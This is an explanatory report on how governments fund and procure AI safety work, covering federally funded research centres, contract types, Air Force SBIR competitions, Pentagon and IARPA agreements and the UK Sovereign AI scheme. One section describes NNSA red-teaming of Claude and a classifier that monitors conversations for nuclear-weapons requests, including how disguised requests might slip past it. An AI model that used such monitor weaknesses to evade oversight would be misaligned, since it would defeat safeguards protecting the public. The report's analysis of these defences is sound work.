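FFRDCs have the most detailed rules. For decades these were in section 35.017 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the main US rulebook for government purchasing. In 2025 the government began rewriting the whole regulation and moved these rules to a new subpart, 35.4. *FAR Part 35* (2025), a line-by-line comparison by the law firm Schwabe, shows that the new text has shorter sentences but nearly the same duties. Koses (2025), in *FAR Class Deviation for FAR Part 35*, told buyers at the General Services Administration, a central purchasing agency, to follow the new text at once.

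The new text is still provisional. The official March 2026 edition of the Federal Acquisition Regulation keeps the old numbering (*35.017-1 Sponsoring agreements*, 2026). The White House budget office, OMB (2026), announced the first formal proposals in June, four of a planned 12 according to *FAR Council Begins Rulemaking to Implement FAR Overhaul* (2026). The public has until 19 October 2026 to comment on the one that covers FFRDCs, according to PolicyRisk's *Feds Launch Revolutionary Acquisition Rule Cleanup* (2026).

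Under both versions, an FFRDC exists to meet a special long-term research need that neither government staff nor ordinary contractors can meet as effectively. The sponsor and the operator sign an agreement that defines the centre's mission and lasts up to five years, and they can renew it for up to five years at a time. At the Energy Department's laboratories, the operating contract also serves as this agreement, under a standard clause reproduced by CustomsMobile.

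The centre gets access to government staff and facilities, and to sensitive and proprietary data, including data that belongs to the government's suppliers. In return, it must act in the public interest, stay free of conflicts of interest and tell the sponsor everything about its affairs. It may not use its access to compete with private companies, and it may not bid against them for federal contracts, except for a contract to run an FFRDC. It can work for other agencies if its sponsor allows it, but only on tasks that the private sector can't do.

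These limits could matter a great deal in AI safety. An AI company that lets outsiders examine an unreleased model would share less with a consultancy that might later sell advice to a rival. An FFRDC is a safer choice because it has no product to improve with what it learns. However, the ban on bidding does not cover the centre's parent organisation, so a university or company that runs an FFRDC can still compete through its other divisions. The sponsor then has to make sure the data stays inside the centre.

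The rules also make it hard to create a new FFRDC. The sponsor must first check that no existing source can do the job, give the public at least 90 days' notice and get the approval of the agency's head. It must also have enough expertise of its own to judge the centre's work. The defence department, the homeland security department and NASA must also report to Congress and wait 60 days before spending money on a new centre. A sponsor that wants AI safety work soon will therefore usually give it to an existing laboratory.

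Before each renewal, the sponsoring agency must review whether it still needs the centre. The review should consider whether another source could do the work, whether the centre is efficient, and whether it has stayed independent and up to date. The head of the agency then decides whether to renew. If the agency no longer needs the centre, it must offer other agencies the chance to take over, and it closes the centre only if none does.

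This review's weakness is that the sponsor carries it out. Officials who have relied on a laboratory for years may be poor judges of whether they could manage without it, and they would have to deal with the disruption if it closed. The rule does not require the sponsor to involve outsiders or publish the result, so the public cannot easily tell a careful renewal from a routine one.

### What a long relationship buys and costs

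Continuity is most useful when old work affects new work. A laboratory that has tested ten generations of AI models can run the same questions on the eleventh and see what has changed. Its staff also know why they dropped some questions and which ones have leaked. A new supplier would get the test files but would have to rediscover much of what the staff know.

However, the knowledge a contracted laboratory builds up also makes it hard to replace. Suppose a sponsor pays an FFRDC $50 million a year to maintain tests for dangerous capabilities. At the five-year review, a rival organisation offers to do the same work for $44 million a year, saving $30 million over the next five years. But the rival would have to recruit cleared experts, build secure rooms and learn how the old tests work, which would cost the sponsor $40 million. The sponsor should therefore keep the FFRDC, which could raise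 its price to almost $52 million a year before the rival became cheaper.

The government has more bargaining power if it owns the site, because a new operator could take over the buildings and most of the staff. Changing operators might then cost only $10 million, so the current operator could charge no more than about $46 million a year without losing the work. The Energy Department has changed operators twice at Los Alamos National Laboratory. The University of California ran it alone from 1943 until 2006, when a consortium that included the university took over, and a second consortium replaced the first in 2018.

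Such a competition tests the operator but not whether the country still needs the laboratory. Thousands of jobs may depend on the site, and local politicians will defend them. As its original mission shrinks, a laboratory has good reason to look for new ones, and AI safety is an obvious candidate. Some laboratories are well suited to it, but a sponsor should still ask whether it would choose this laboratory if the laboratory did not already exist.

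Laboratories also struggle to hire AI researchers. An AI company can offer them shares, a high salary, its newest model and a great deal of computing power. A laboratory can offer secure employment, public service and problems that exist nowhere else. This is more likely to attract a weapons physicist than a machine-learning engineer, who has many more places to work. Contracted laboratories are therefore most useful for AI safety work that depends on scarce knowledge of a danger, such as a weapon or a disease, and least useful for work that depends on knowledge of the newest AI models.

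A laboratory with one main customer won't neglect that customer for a better-paying one, but it may hesitate to report that the customer's favourite project has failed. The rules require the laboratory to be objective and independent, but the agency that funds it also judges whether it has been.

### A classifier for nuclear-weapons questions

A partnership between the AI company Anthropic and the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) shows this division of knowledge. The NNSA is the part of the Energy Department that looks after US nuclear weapons, and it sponsors Lawrence Livermore and Los Alamos. In August 2025 the partners announced a classifier, an AI system that sorts content into categories. It monitors conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and flags those in which someone may be seeking help with a nuclear weapon.

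Anthropic could not have built a good classifier alone. US law treats information about nuclear weapon design as secret even when a private person works it out, so a company that wrote its own detailed test might produce material it had no right to hold. It would also struggle to tell a dangerous answer from one that merely sounded dangerous. The NNSA knew what was dangerous, but it did not control the model or see users' questions.

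The work began in April 2024 with red-teaming, in which experts try to make a system misbehave. NNSA staff red-teamed Claude in a secure environment for about a year. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reported that the models included Claude 3.5 Sonnet and that Amazon Web Services helped prepare Claude for government use. Anthropic did not publish the findings because they were too sensitive.

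The NNSA then listed signs that distinguish a worrying conversation from a harmless one about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. Anthropic says the NNSA wrote the list at a classification level that allowed the company's staff to read it. This was probably the government's most valuable contribution, because it let a company use secret knowledge without learning the secrets themselves.

Anthropic's engineers used the list to build the classifier. They needed examples to test it, but the company would not hand over its customers' conversations and the NNSA could not release classified material. Anthropic therefore used sample prompts from the NNSA to generate artificial ones. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that there were more than 300. Anthropic ran the classifier on these prompts and sent the results to the NNSA, which checked each label.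 Anthropic then adjusted the classifier and repeated the process.

In the published test, the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and raised no false alarms. Overall, it labelled 96.2% of the prompts correctly. Its only errors were missed harmful prompts, which made up 3.8% of all the prompts and 5.2% of the harmful ones, so about 73% of the prompts must have been harmful (3.8 ÷ 5.2). If there were 300 prompts, about 219 were harmful and 81 harmless.

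A perfect score on 81 harmless prompts is limited evidence that the classifier rarely raises false alarms. Even if it wrongly flagged 3.6% of harmless conversations, it would have about a one-in-twenty chance of getting through all 81 without a mistake. The false-alarm rate matters because nearly all real conversations about nuclear subjects are harmless. If 100 out of a million such conversations were dangerous, the classifier would catch about 95 of them, but the number of false alarms would depend heavily on how often it flags harmless conversations.

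| Harmless conversations wrongly flagged | False alarms | Share of flagged conversations that are dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6% | about 36,000 | 0.3% |
| 0.1% | about 1,000 | 9% |
| 0.01% | about 100 | 49% |

To show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 0.1%, Anthropic would need to test about 3,000 harmless prompts with no false alarms. The partners could generate that many. A harder problem is that the test prompts came from the same partnership that wrote the list of warning signs. Someone seeking help with a weapon might disguise the request in ways neither partner had thought of. The figures would also be too favourable if Anthropic tested the classifier on prompts it had already used to adjust it.

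Anthropic ran the classifier experimentally on part of Claude's traffic, an amount that Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) called limited. The classifier soon raised false alarms when events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news and people discussed them with Claude. A second system, which reviews and summarises groups of flagged conversations together, classified these as harmless. This second step makes a classifier with many false alarms usable, since people could not read tens of thousands of conversations to find each handful of dangerous ones.

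The classifier also caught some of Anthropic's own testers, who were sending Claude dangerous-looking prompts and didn't know the classifier was running. This is better evidence than the results on artificial prompts, because the testers weren't trying to suit the classifier. But Anthropic has published no detection rate from real use, and both the figures and the account of how well the classifier works come from the company. Anthropic also doesn't separate what the national laboratories did from what the NNSA's own officials did. The case is therefore clearer evidence for the value of the government's secret knowledge than for the value of using a contracted laboratory to organise it.

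The classifier came into use unusually easily because Anthropic both built it and runs the service that needed it. Other AI companies would have to adopt it separately. Anthropic said it would share its approach through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and a spokesperson told FedScoop that other companies could easily use the tool. They have no duty to adopt it, and someone refused by one model can try another.

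The partnership then ran into a political dispute unrelated to the classifier. In February 2026 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its technology. According to PBS's *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*, most agencies had to stop immediately, while the Pentagon had six months to do so.

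Axios reported in *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026) that Lawrence Livermore had made Claude available across the laboratory, which has nearly 10,000 scientists and researchers. In March, an NNSA spokesperson told Salem that the Energy Department was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and all its uses of the company's technology (*Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*, 2026).

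Anthropic could keep running the classifier on its own service whatever the department decided. But the list of warning signs will go out of date as models improve and people find new ways to ask, and Anthropic needs the NNSA's help to update it. The sponsoring agreement assures a laboratory of support for up to five years at a time, but gives no such assurance to an AI company that works with the laboratory. A sponsor that wants a lasting safeguard therefore needs a separate agreement, preferably with more than one company, on who will maintain it.

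### The Genesis Mission

The national laboratories' largest AI effort is the Genesis Mission, a Trump administration programme that uses AI to speed up scientific research. *Trump administration launches $5B AI initiative aimed at advancing science* (Riddle, 2026) reports that the $5 billion initiative has funded nearly 300 research efforts. The Energy Department leads it. The laboratories bring supercomputers and decades of experimental data, and industrial partners bring AI models. Anthropic announced that it would take part as one of these partners.

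Part of the money comes through open competition. In March 2026 the department offered $293 million to teams from national laboratories, universities and companies, according to *Trump’s $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds* (Liu, 2026). The teams were to apply AI to more than 20 national challenges, including advanced manufacturing, biotechnology, nuclear energy and quantum information science. First-phase awards are worth $500,000 to $750,000, and second-phase awards $6 million to $15 million over three years. The small awards could be a cheap first test of each idea.

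Other agencies have since joined Genesis. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, said in August that it would run two Genesis efforts through its centres for AI in manufacturing and in critical infrastructure.

Very little of this appears to concern AI safety. In the challenges Liu lists, AI is a tool for other sciences, and neither Liu nor Riddle reports any money set aside for making AI systems safer. Using AI to design a better reactor might make nuclear power safer, but it would not show whether the AI system could be trusted. NIST's work on critical infrastructure may be closer to AI safety, because power grid operators need to know how an AI system behaves when it fails.

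The programme's critics worry more about funding for the rest of science. Asad Ramzanali, a former White House science official, told Liu that he welcomed the $293 million but was concerned that the president's budget also proposed cutting the National Science Foundation by 55%. The foundation pays for much of the country's basic research, including early work that led to modern AI. Its budget would fall from about $8.8 billion to $4.0 billion in 2027 if Congress agreed.

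Scientists are already adjusting to the new priorities. Farren Isaacs, a biologist at Yale, learned in January that the government was ending the programme behind a grant he had hoped to renew. His laboratory was already developing AI methods to design genomes, so he wrote a proposal for the Genesis Mission and won funding. He told Riddle he was fortunate that his research fitted. AI safety researchers could similarly present their work as a way to make scientific AI more reliable, but they would have to study the failures that matter to scientists, such as a wrong prediction about a material, before those that matter to the public.

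The programme could still help them by giving them time on its computers. Many interpretability experiments need more computing power than a university can afford, and the national laboratories have some of the world's largest supercomputers. But Darío Gil, who leads the Genesis Mission, says the government is short of supercomputing capacity for AI. Unless the Energy Department reserves some capacity for safety research, those experiments will compete for time with more than 20 national challenges it already backs.

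## Can ordinary procurement buy a capability that does not exist yet?

A sponsor that doesn't need a permanent laboratory can buy from ordinary suppliers. This works well for products that already exist. If nobody has built the product yet, the sponsor can usually buy only an attempt to build it, and the contract has to specify who pays if the attempt fails or costs more than expected.

### How a normal purchase works

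In a normal purchase, the buyer writes a requirement, suppliers bid to meet it, and the buyer awards the contract to the best bid, then checks the delivered product against the requirement before accepting it. Suppliers use the requirement to work out a price, the buyer uses it to compare bids, and both rely on it if they later disagree about whether the product is good enough.

Governments can easily buy existing AI products through ordinary procurement. In August 2025 the General Services Administration (2025) arranged for federal agencies to buy OpenAI's ChatGPT Enterprise for $1 per agency. A newer deal also covers state, local and tribal governments, with no licence fee and half-price usage, according to OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026). Officials could try the product before buying it, so nobody had to guess whether it could be made.

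Suppose an agency wants the tool from the earlier example, which would detect when an AI agent has departed from its instructions. If the contract only requires the tool to catch 95% of departures, a supplier could meet it by flagging almost everything. The agency could add a limit on false alarms, but it doesn't know how low a rate any method can achieve. It also has to define a departure and choose which agents to test the tool on, though it may be using different agents by the time the supplier delivers.

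A programme manager at a research agency can change such a target as the work goes on. A purchaser has less freedom, because the losing suppliers bid against the original requirement and might have won under the new one. The purchaser also has only one supplier left to negotiate with, who can charge a high price for the change. The alternative is to accept a tool that passes the agreed test but is of little use.

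The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits US agencies for Congress, found in 2024 and 2025 that the Department of Defense had struggled to carry out changes meant to deliver weapons faster. GAO said that slow development in a fixed sequence of steps remained normal as a result.

### Who pays if the work costs more

Suppose a tool will cost either $10 million or $50 million to build, with equal probability, and nobody will know which until the work is well under way. The average cost is $30 million. The supplier has $10 million in reserve, so a larger loss would ruin it. The table compares four contracts, leaving out the supplier's normal profit.

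| Contract | Buyer pays if cost is $10m | Buyer pays if cost is $50m | Buyer's average payment | Supplier's gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed price of $30m | $30m | $30m | $30m | +$20m or –$20m |
| Fixed price of $40m | $40m | $40m | $40m | +$30m or –$10m |
| Actual costs | $10m | $50m | $30m | None |
| Target of $30m, difference shared equally | $20m | $40m | $30m | +$10m or –$10m |

A fixed price of $30 million covers the average cost, but half the time the actual cost would be high enough to ruin the supplier, and the buyer may then lose the tool as well. A careful supplier would ask for at least $40 million, so that it could survive the loss if costs ran high.

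A less careful rival might bid $15 million and plan to ask for more if the work proves expensive. The buyer will probably choose the rival, as the Air Force favoured optimistic companies in Hitch's account. Half the time the work costs $50 million and the rival asks for another $35 million, which the buyer may have to pay because it has no tool yet. On average the buyer would pay $32.5 million, which is less than the careful supplier wanted. But it would be carrying the risk it thought it had passed on, with a budget of only $15 million.

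If the buyer agrees to pay actual costs, the supplier is protected from overruns and has no reason to pad its price, but it also gains nothing by saving money. If looser control raises both possible costs by a third, the average rises to $40 million and the buyer no longer saves anything compared with the careful fixed price. The buyer also has to pay auditors to check that the costs are genuine.

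Sharing the difference is a compromise. The supplier keeps half of every dollar it saves and pays half of every dollar it overspends, and it can survive the worst case. But the buyer still needs auditors, and the supplier has reason to argue for a high cost target at the start.

All four contracts assume that the tool can be built. A fixed price paid only on delivery also puts the technical risk on the supplier. If an attempt costs $20 million and has a 10% chance of success, as in the earlier example, the supplier must charge $200 million for a working tool to break even on average. No single user would pay that for something worth $30 million to it. A government buying for all twenty users could justify the price, but few small companies could afford nine failures before a success.

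### Ways to buy an attempt

Governments have several ways to soften these problems. Each gives up some of the checks that come with a normal purchase.

A **staged contract** lets a buyer, like a research agency, stop after a small first piece of work. Suppose the tool above is worth $40 million to the buyer, and a $2 million study would show whether it will cost $10 million or $50 million. If the buyer goes ahead only when the cost is low, its expected gain is $13 million, compared with $10 million if it commits at the start and pays whatever the tool costs.

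But the supplier that did the study would know more than the buyer, and could quote $39 million for work that will cost $10 million. The buyer could prevent this by paying a second supplier to do its own study, which reduces the expected gain to $11 million but makes the two suppliers compete on price. A staged contract also weakens scrutiny of the full cost. Officials who would question a $50 million project may readily approve a $2 million study, and later find it hard to refuse the next stage.

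An **other transaction agreement** lets a US agency and a developer negotiate terms that standard contracts fix in advance, such as when payments fall due and who owns the results. GAO's *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025) reports that defence officials value this flexibility for prototypes, and that it can attract companies that haven't worked with the defence department before. In exchange, the government has less oversight of the developer's costs. Officials often return to standard contracts when they are ready to buy in quantity, and they planned to do so for 10 of the 18 weapon systems GAO examined.

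Losing bidders may also have fewer ways to complain. GAO normally rules on protests against federal contract awards. But according to the legal publisher PubKGroup, GAO reasoned in a case brought by the aircraft maker Air Tractor that it might have no jurisdiction if an agency had bought through something other than a contract. Agencies can also miss internal checks. In an earlier review of 11 prototype agreements, GAO found that two, including a $7.8 million DARPA agreement, had gone ahead without the required higher-level review. HSToday's *Defense Department's Use of OTAs Has Spiked Significantly, GAO Finds* adds that officials later reviewed both and found nothing wrong with them.

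The larger gap is that the Department of Defense did not know how many of its prototype agreements had led directly to production, according to GAO, although it committed more than $16 billion through them in the 2024 financial year. The department counted $2 billion in other transaction agreements for production, but did not track standard contracts that grew out of prototypes. Nobody can therefore say whether the faster route delivers more useful equipment. Use of the route may also have stopped growing. GovWin IQ's *An Update on Defense Other Transaction Authority and Commercial Solutions Opening Use* (2025) found no real increase in non-traditional purchasing, although the defence secretary had called for a more modern approach to buying software that March.

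Buying quickly can also reduce testing. The Pentagon has a separate fast-track route for weapon prototypes, with about 110 active projects in February 2026. The Pentagon's independent test office had only 15 of them on its oversight list, according to Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had ordered the office to cut its authorised civilian posts from 126 to 30. Its staff warned that the armed services could use rapid prototyping to avoid legally required tests. An AI safety tool bought just as quickly could go into use before anyone had tried to defeat it.

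A government can also act as an **early customer**, buying from a young company before its product has a track record. This gives the company income and a real setting to test its technology. The buyer usually has to relax its financial checks, because a start-up may have little revenue and almost no reserves. If the company fails halfway through, the buyer may lose its money and access to the people who understood the work.

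**Small-business research awards** spread modest sums across many companies. The main US scheme is Small Business Innovation Research (SBIR), in which 11 federal agencies take part. A first award pays for a proof of concept, and a larger second award pays for a prototype. Companies don't compete on price as long as they stay below a maximum. The first award may produce only a report, so the agency often has no working product to accept or reject. Some companies, which critics call "SBIR mills", rely on these awards for income and show little interest in selling anything.

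### Narrow and open requests at the US Air Force

The best evidence on how to write the request comes from *Opening up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2024), which compares two kinds of SBIR competition at the US Air Force. In Conventional competitions, the older kind, officials name the technology they want, such as a conductive coating to replace the silver paint on advanced aircraft. In May 2018 the Air Force added Open competitions, where companies could propose any technology they thought the Air Force might need.

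Howell and colleagues used a regression-discontinuity design, which compares applicants just above and just below a cut-off. Comparing all winners with all losers would be misleading, because strong companies are more likely to win and also more likely to succeed without the award. Suppose an agency ranks 100 proposals and can fund 40. The companies ranked 40th and 41st are probably very similar, but only the 40th gets an award. If companies just above the cut-off later do much better than those just below it, the award is the likely cause.

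The Air Force's procedure suits this method because one evaluator cannot easily push a favourite above the cut-off. Several evaluators score each proposal separately for its technology, team and commercial prospects, and the available budget sets the cut-off. Howell and colleagues found no sign of scores bunching just above it, and the companies on either side had similar histories.

The full records cover 21,365 proposals from 2003 to 2019. The main comparison uses 2,283 companies that applied between 2017 and 2019 and had never won an SBIR award. The researchers followed them until early 2023.

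| | Conventional competitions | Open competitions |
|---|---|---|
| Size of first award | About $150,000 for nine months | About $50,000 for three months |
| Effect of winning on the chance of a later military contract outside SBIR | No clear effect | +11.4 percentage points |
| Effect on the chance of venture capital | No clear effect | +12 percentage points |
| Effect on the chance of a later patent | No positive effect | +8.9 percentage points |
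| Effect on the chance of further SBIR awards | An increase, on weak evidence | No effect |

The first effect means that for about every nine Open awards, costing roughly $440,000 in total, one more company later won a military contract. The best-known example is Anduril, which makes military hardware and software. Its first US government contract was an Open award in 2019, and by the end of 2023 it had won at least $756 million in military contracts. Anduril might have succeeded without the award, so the comparison across thousands of companies is better evidence than this one case.

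Open competitions also attracted different companies, more often based in places such as Silicon Valley. To test whether this explained the results, Howell and colleagues looked at 507 companies that had applied to a Conventional competition before an Open one. Winning an Open award still raised their chance of a later military contract by about 15 percentage points. The researchers also found that Conventional competitions had a more positive effect on patenting when the request was loose enough to draw a wide range of proposals. A buyer can therefore benefit from loosening a request while keeping its subject.

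Howell and colleagues think Open competitions work because companies know about uses for their technology that the Air Force hasn't thought of. A small award gives a company a reason to find an interested military customer. The company can then show investors that a much larger contract may follow. About half of the winners' later military contracts came from outside the Air Force, so other parts of the military also benefited from the awards it funded.

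### What the Air Force results mean for AI safety

The main difficulty in applying this explanation to AI safety is that it depends on a commercial market. The Open competitions encouraged companies to adapt something they were already developing for private customers. That approach suits a tool that monitors a company's own AI agents, but not a proof that protects the public from another company's agent. An open request might therefore bring in mostly safety work that companies already have reason to fund.

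The measures of success also fit safety work poorly, and none of them shows whether a technology worked. Howell and colleagues could match a later contract to a company but not to the technology in its award, so a company that won an award for monitoring AI agents and then sold the military an unrelated drone would count as a success. The measures might also count a company as a failure if it built an excellent safety test and gave it away.

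The size of the effects is also uncertain. The estimate for later military contracts has a wide margin of error, and Howell and colleagues advise caution about its exact value. They found no effect from winning the larger second award, which pays for the prototype, though companies may work harder on the first because they hope to win the second. Rathje worked for the Air Force, and Howell served as an unpaid government employee to do the research. These roles gave the team access to confidential scores, but they also make it more valuable for outsiders to repeat the study.

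An AI safety buyer could still use the central idea by asking for ways to reduce the harm from agents that ignore their instructions, instead of asking for software that reads the agents' logs. Suppliers might then propose a better log reader, a way to limit what agents can reach, or something the buyer hadn't considered. The buyer would need skilled evaluators to compare such different proposals and would have to decide how to test the winner.

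### The Pentagon's agreements with four AI companies

In 2025 the Pentagon signed prototype agreements with four companies that build frontier models, OpenAI in June and Anthropic, Google and xAI in July. Each was an "other transaction" agreement worth up to $200 million. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) said the aim was to speed up the department's adoption of AI. The companies would develop systems in which AI agents carry out military, intelligence and office work.

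The Department of Defense's *Contracts For Jul. 14, 2025* (2025) describes each of the July awards in the same words, as prototypes of frontier AI for "critical national security challenges" in warfighting and administration. (It lists the award that appears to be xAI's under the name AIQ Phase LLC.) The Pentagon was paying companies to find out what their models could do for it, and no bidder could work out a price from a description this broad.

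It also committed far less than the headlines suggested. Each agreement guaranteed $1,999,998 at the start, which is 1% of its $200 million ceiling. Breaking Defense's *‘OpenAI For Government’ launches with $200M win from Pentagon CDAO* (2025) contrasted OpenAI's award, which was due to finish in about a year, with large technology contracts that run for many years and guarantee only a small part of their stated value. But OpenAI's award soon looked more like those contracts. In March 2026 the federal record still showed a total of $2.0 million and a potential value of $1,999,999, with the end date moved to June 2027, according to the contract database HigherGov. OpenAI may have earned more from the department under other agreements, but this one had come nowhere near its ceiling.

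These were fixed-amount agreements, so the companies had to cover any extra costs, and the Pentagon could lose only about $2 million per company unless it chose to spend more. HigherGov's copy of the record for Anthropic's agreement lists it as exempt from the government's Cost Accounting Standards, but the exemption matters less than it would if the government were paying actual costs.

Companies of this size could easily absorb a cost overrun. OpenAI claimed $10 billion in annual revenue when it signed, and could afford to lose money on a prototype if it expected larger sales later, but a small company that specialises in AI safety could not. The Pentagon could therefore safely offer these four companies a fixed amount, but the same terms might keep out smaller ones.

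The award notices don't mention who owns the results. Other transaction agreements leave this to negotiation, but the companies had already built the most valuable property, their AI models, before they signed. The government has more reason to negotiate over the new parts, such as records of how a model performed and software that connects it to military data. Without rights to these, the government could struggle to replace one company's model with another's.

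Safety was a minor part of what the Pentagon bought. OpenAI described work on health care for service members, procurement data and cyber defence. The closest item to AI safety in *Pentagon Awards Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI Contracts* (Bowden, 2025) is Anthropic's plan to help reduce hostile uses of AI. The notices don't make payment depend on a safety test. *A Guide to the Pentagon’s Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) reports that the developers set some limits of their own, and that the Pentagon later labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" in the dispute over them.

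### IARPA's new programmes

In April 2026 IARPA announced five AI programmes that would use other transaction agreements instead of its usual research contracts. *IARPA Unveils Five AI-Focused Research Programs to Advance Intelligence Capabilities* (Smith, 2026) reports that the agency wanted to make awards faster and attract commercial companies.

None of the five programmes is mainly about AI safety. ARCADE would help engineers design electrical circuits, and DECIPHER would interpret slang and coded language. LocUS would use a video's images and sound to work out where it was filmed. MOVES would use video to assess neurological conditions. COSMIC's AI agents would use data from commercial satellites and other sensors to answer questions about changes on the ground. Its users will need to know when the agents are wrong, but IARPA presents the programme as a way to produce intelligence.

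The risk depends partly on who applies. A prototype project can qualify if a non-profit research institution or a company that does little defence work plays a significant part, or if all the main participants outside government are either small businesses or companies that do little defence work. Otherwise, at least a third of the money must come from outside the federal government. On a $9 million project, a large defence company working alone would have to find at least $3 million. The company would share the loss if the project failed, so it has a reason to turn down work it doubts will succeed.

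These conditions could suit AI safety research. A non-profit institute that tests AI models could qualify without paying a third of the cost, and could bring in an AI company as a partner. The partners would negotiate ownership with IARPA, so they could agree at the start whether to publish a test or keep it secret. But IARPA would first have to ask for safety work. Its director, Russell Miller, describes the agency as the entry point for the intelligence agencies' technology requirements, which suggests it will start from what those agencies want.

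### The UK's Sovereign AI procurement scheme

The UK government is trying to become an early customer of British AI companies. Sovereign AI, a government unit that also invests in such companies, asked for views on the idea in April 2026. Its notice, reproduced in *Request for Information* on the tender website Stotles, gave a value of £80 million and proposed contracts of up to £5 million. The scheme opened on 31 August with £100 million, and by December the total had reached £180 million.

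The scheme lowers the usual barriers. Sovereign AI's *Making procurement work for Britain's AI startups* (2026) explains that companies need no minimum turnover, assets or cash reserves, and may be paid in advance if they would otherwise run short of money. Contracts range from £250,000 to £10 million, but most should be worth £1 million to £3 million. At that size, £180 million would pay for 60 to 180 contracts, so the government could accept many failures.

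When the government pays in advance, it carries much of the risk that a supplier will collapse. The supplier still risks its time, and the contract doesn't oblige any department to buy the finished product. Companies keep the intellectual property they create and may sell it to others. Under the April proposal, the government would keep the right to use the results but take no share of the profits. These terms give a company a good reason to finish the work, but taxpayers will gain little from a commercial success unless public services use the product.

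The government named the first two winners on 2 December 2026. The Cabinet Office's *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs* reports that Arondite, a defence technology company, won £3.1 million to build software that lets the armed forces swap one AI model for another without replacing the systems around it. Doubleword won £2 million over 18 months to give government access to openly available AI models and halve the cost of running them. The two contracts total less than 3% of the £180 million.

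Neither company is being paid mainly for safety. Arondite's software could help indirectly, because a department that can change models easily can stop using one that proves unsafe. A buyer can check whether Doubleword has met its target by measuring the cost of running a model before and after. A 50% cut in the risk from AI agents would be much harder to measure.

One of the scheme's first four challenges concerns safety. Companies will work with the National Cyber Security Centre, the UK's authority on computer security, to assess and reduce the risks of using AI agents. Sovereign AI's *Offer Beyond Investment* describes two possible results. One is a method, ideally automated, that helps an organisation's head of security judge the risk of a particular agent in a particular setting. The other is a way to make agents safer through their design, monitoring and controls. The challenge is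 an open request about a defined problem, similar to the looser Conventional competitions that did better in the Air Force study. The tool for detecting agents that depart from their instructions could compete in this challenge.

The UK government's *£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services* describes a scheme for technology that has moved beyond early research and is ready for tests in real settings. An early interpretability method would probably need support from a body such as ARIA before it could qualify.

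Sovereign AI also prefers solutions to the agent challenge that many organisations can adopt, such as those built on open-source software, which anyone may use and modify. That would help users who could never have paid for the work. But it is hard to reconcile with the hope that companies will make their money from the intellectual property they keep. A company that gives its monitoring tool away could still sell support and updates, but if that income is too small, the contract has to cover nearly the whole cost of development. The next round opens on 7 December 2026, and companies that bid for safety work will have to allow for this in their price.

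## How does a research result get into use?

Research funding usually stops once there is a working prototype. Many good results then never get into use, often because nobody has the job of developing them further. This gap between prototype and use is known as the valley of death.

### Six steps after the demonstration

Suppose a team has built a tool that, in laboratory tests, detects when an AI agent departs from its instructions. A power company wants to use the tool on the agents that schedule its repairs. The table lists what still has to happen.

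| Step | At the power company | If nobody does it |
|---|---|---|
| Name a recipient | The head of grid operations agrees to take the tool | The team gives demonstrations to people who can't adopt it |
| Agree what the team must show | The tool must catch 95% of departures with at most one false alarm a day | The company raises a new objection after each demonstration |
| Fund the middle stage | Somebody pays to turn laboratory code into a product | The team breaks up |
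| Integrate the tool | Engineers connect it to the company's agents, logs and alarm desk | The tool runs only on the team's own computers |
| Certify it | The company's safety auditors accept it | Operators may not rely on it |
| Maintain it | A named team updates it when the agents change | It gradually stops working |

The recipient comes first because the other steps depend on what that recipient needs. US military research programmes often also set out the next step in a written technology transition agreement between the developer and the intended user. These agreements don't fund the work, but many of the officials interviewed for *Defense Technology Development*, a 2013 GAO review, thought the agreements helped hold people to their commitments.

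The middle stage can cost far more than the discovery. DARPA spent nearly $200 million over more than 15 years on high-temperature superconductors, materials that carry electricity without resistance when cooled. According to the Potomac Institute for Policy Studies' *Transitioning DARPA Technology* (2001), only 10% to 20% of this went on early development. The rest paid for testing whether the technology suited particular military uses. A sponsor that budgets only for the discovery may therefore be covering a fifth of the cost or less.

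### Where each model tends to break

A dedicated research agency is most likely to fail at finding a recipient and paying for the stage between research and use. The Potomac Institute found that rapid turnover among DARPA's programme managers made transition harder, and that the agency had few ways to promote a product after its programme ended. Many military customers complained that DARPA stopped too early. They often needed money immediately to take over a project, but the Pentagon's rigid budget process made that money hard to find.

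A contracted laboratory is better at maintaining a tool, because it can keep the same team for years, and its sponsor is often ready to adopt it. The laboratory tends to struggle when the tool has to reach other users. A federally funded research centre is not allowed to use its privileged access to compete with private companies, so a company usually has to turn the tool into a product. That company may have nobody who understands how the tool works. The nuclear classifier did not have this problem because its developer was also its user.

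Ordinary procurement starts with a user, so the result usually has a recipient. It is most likely to fail after the prototype, when buying the finished product requires a new decision and a larger budget from the user. GAO's *Best Practices*, an earlier review, found that the Department of Defense had no defined phase for transition. Weapons programmes took on technologies that were not ready, then tried to finish them while designing the product. GAO contrasted this with organisations that appoint relationship managers to sort out problems between the laboratory and the product team.

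### GAO's review of DARPA

In *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2015), GAO tried to measure how often research reached military users, known as transition, across 150 programmes that DARPA had successfully completed in the previous five financial years. GAO found some successes but could not calculate a reliable overall rate, because DARPA defined and assessed transition inconsistently and did not track it well. Nextgov's *Watchdog* (2015) describes one case in which DARPA recorded "follow-on development" but GAO recorded no transition, because the programme's funding had been terminated.

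GAO instead examined ten programmes chosen at random and identified four factors that contributed to success:

- military or commercial demand for the technology
- a link to a field in which DARPA had a lasting interest
- close work with the organisations that might take the result
- clear technical goals that the team achieved

GAO considered demand and DARPA's lasting interest the most important factors in whether a research result got into use. Both were generally visible at the start, so a programme manager could check for them before spending much money. But the ten programmes it studied are too few to show how much each factor matters. An agency that insisted on existing demand would also reject safety tools that no user has thought to ask for.

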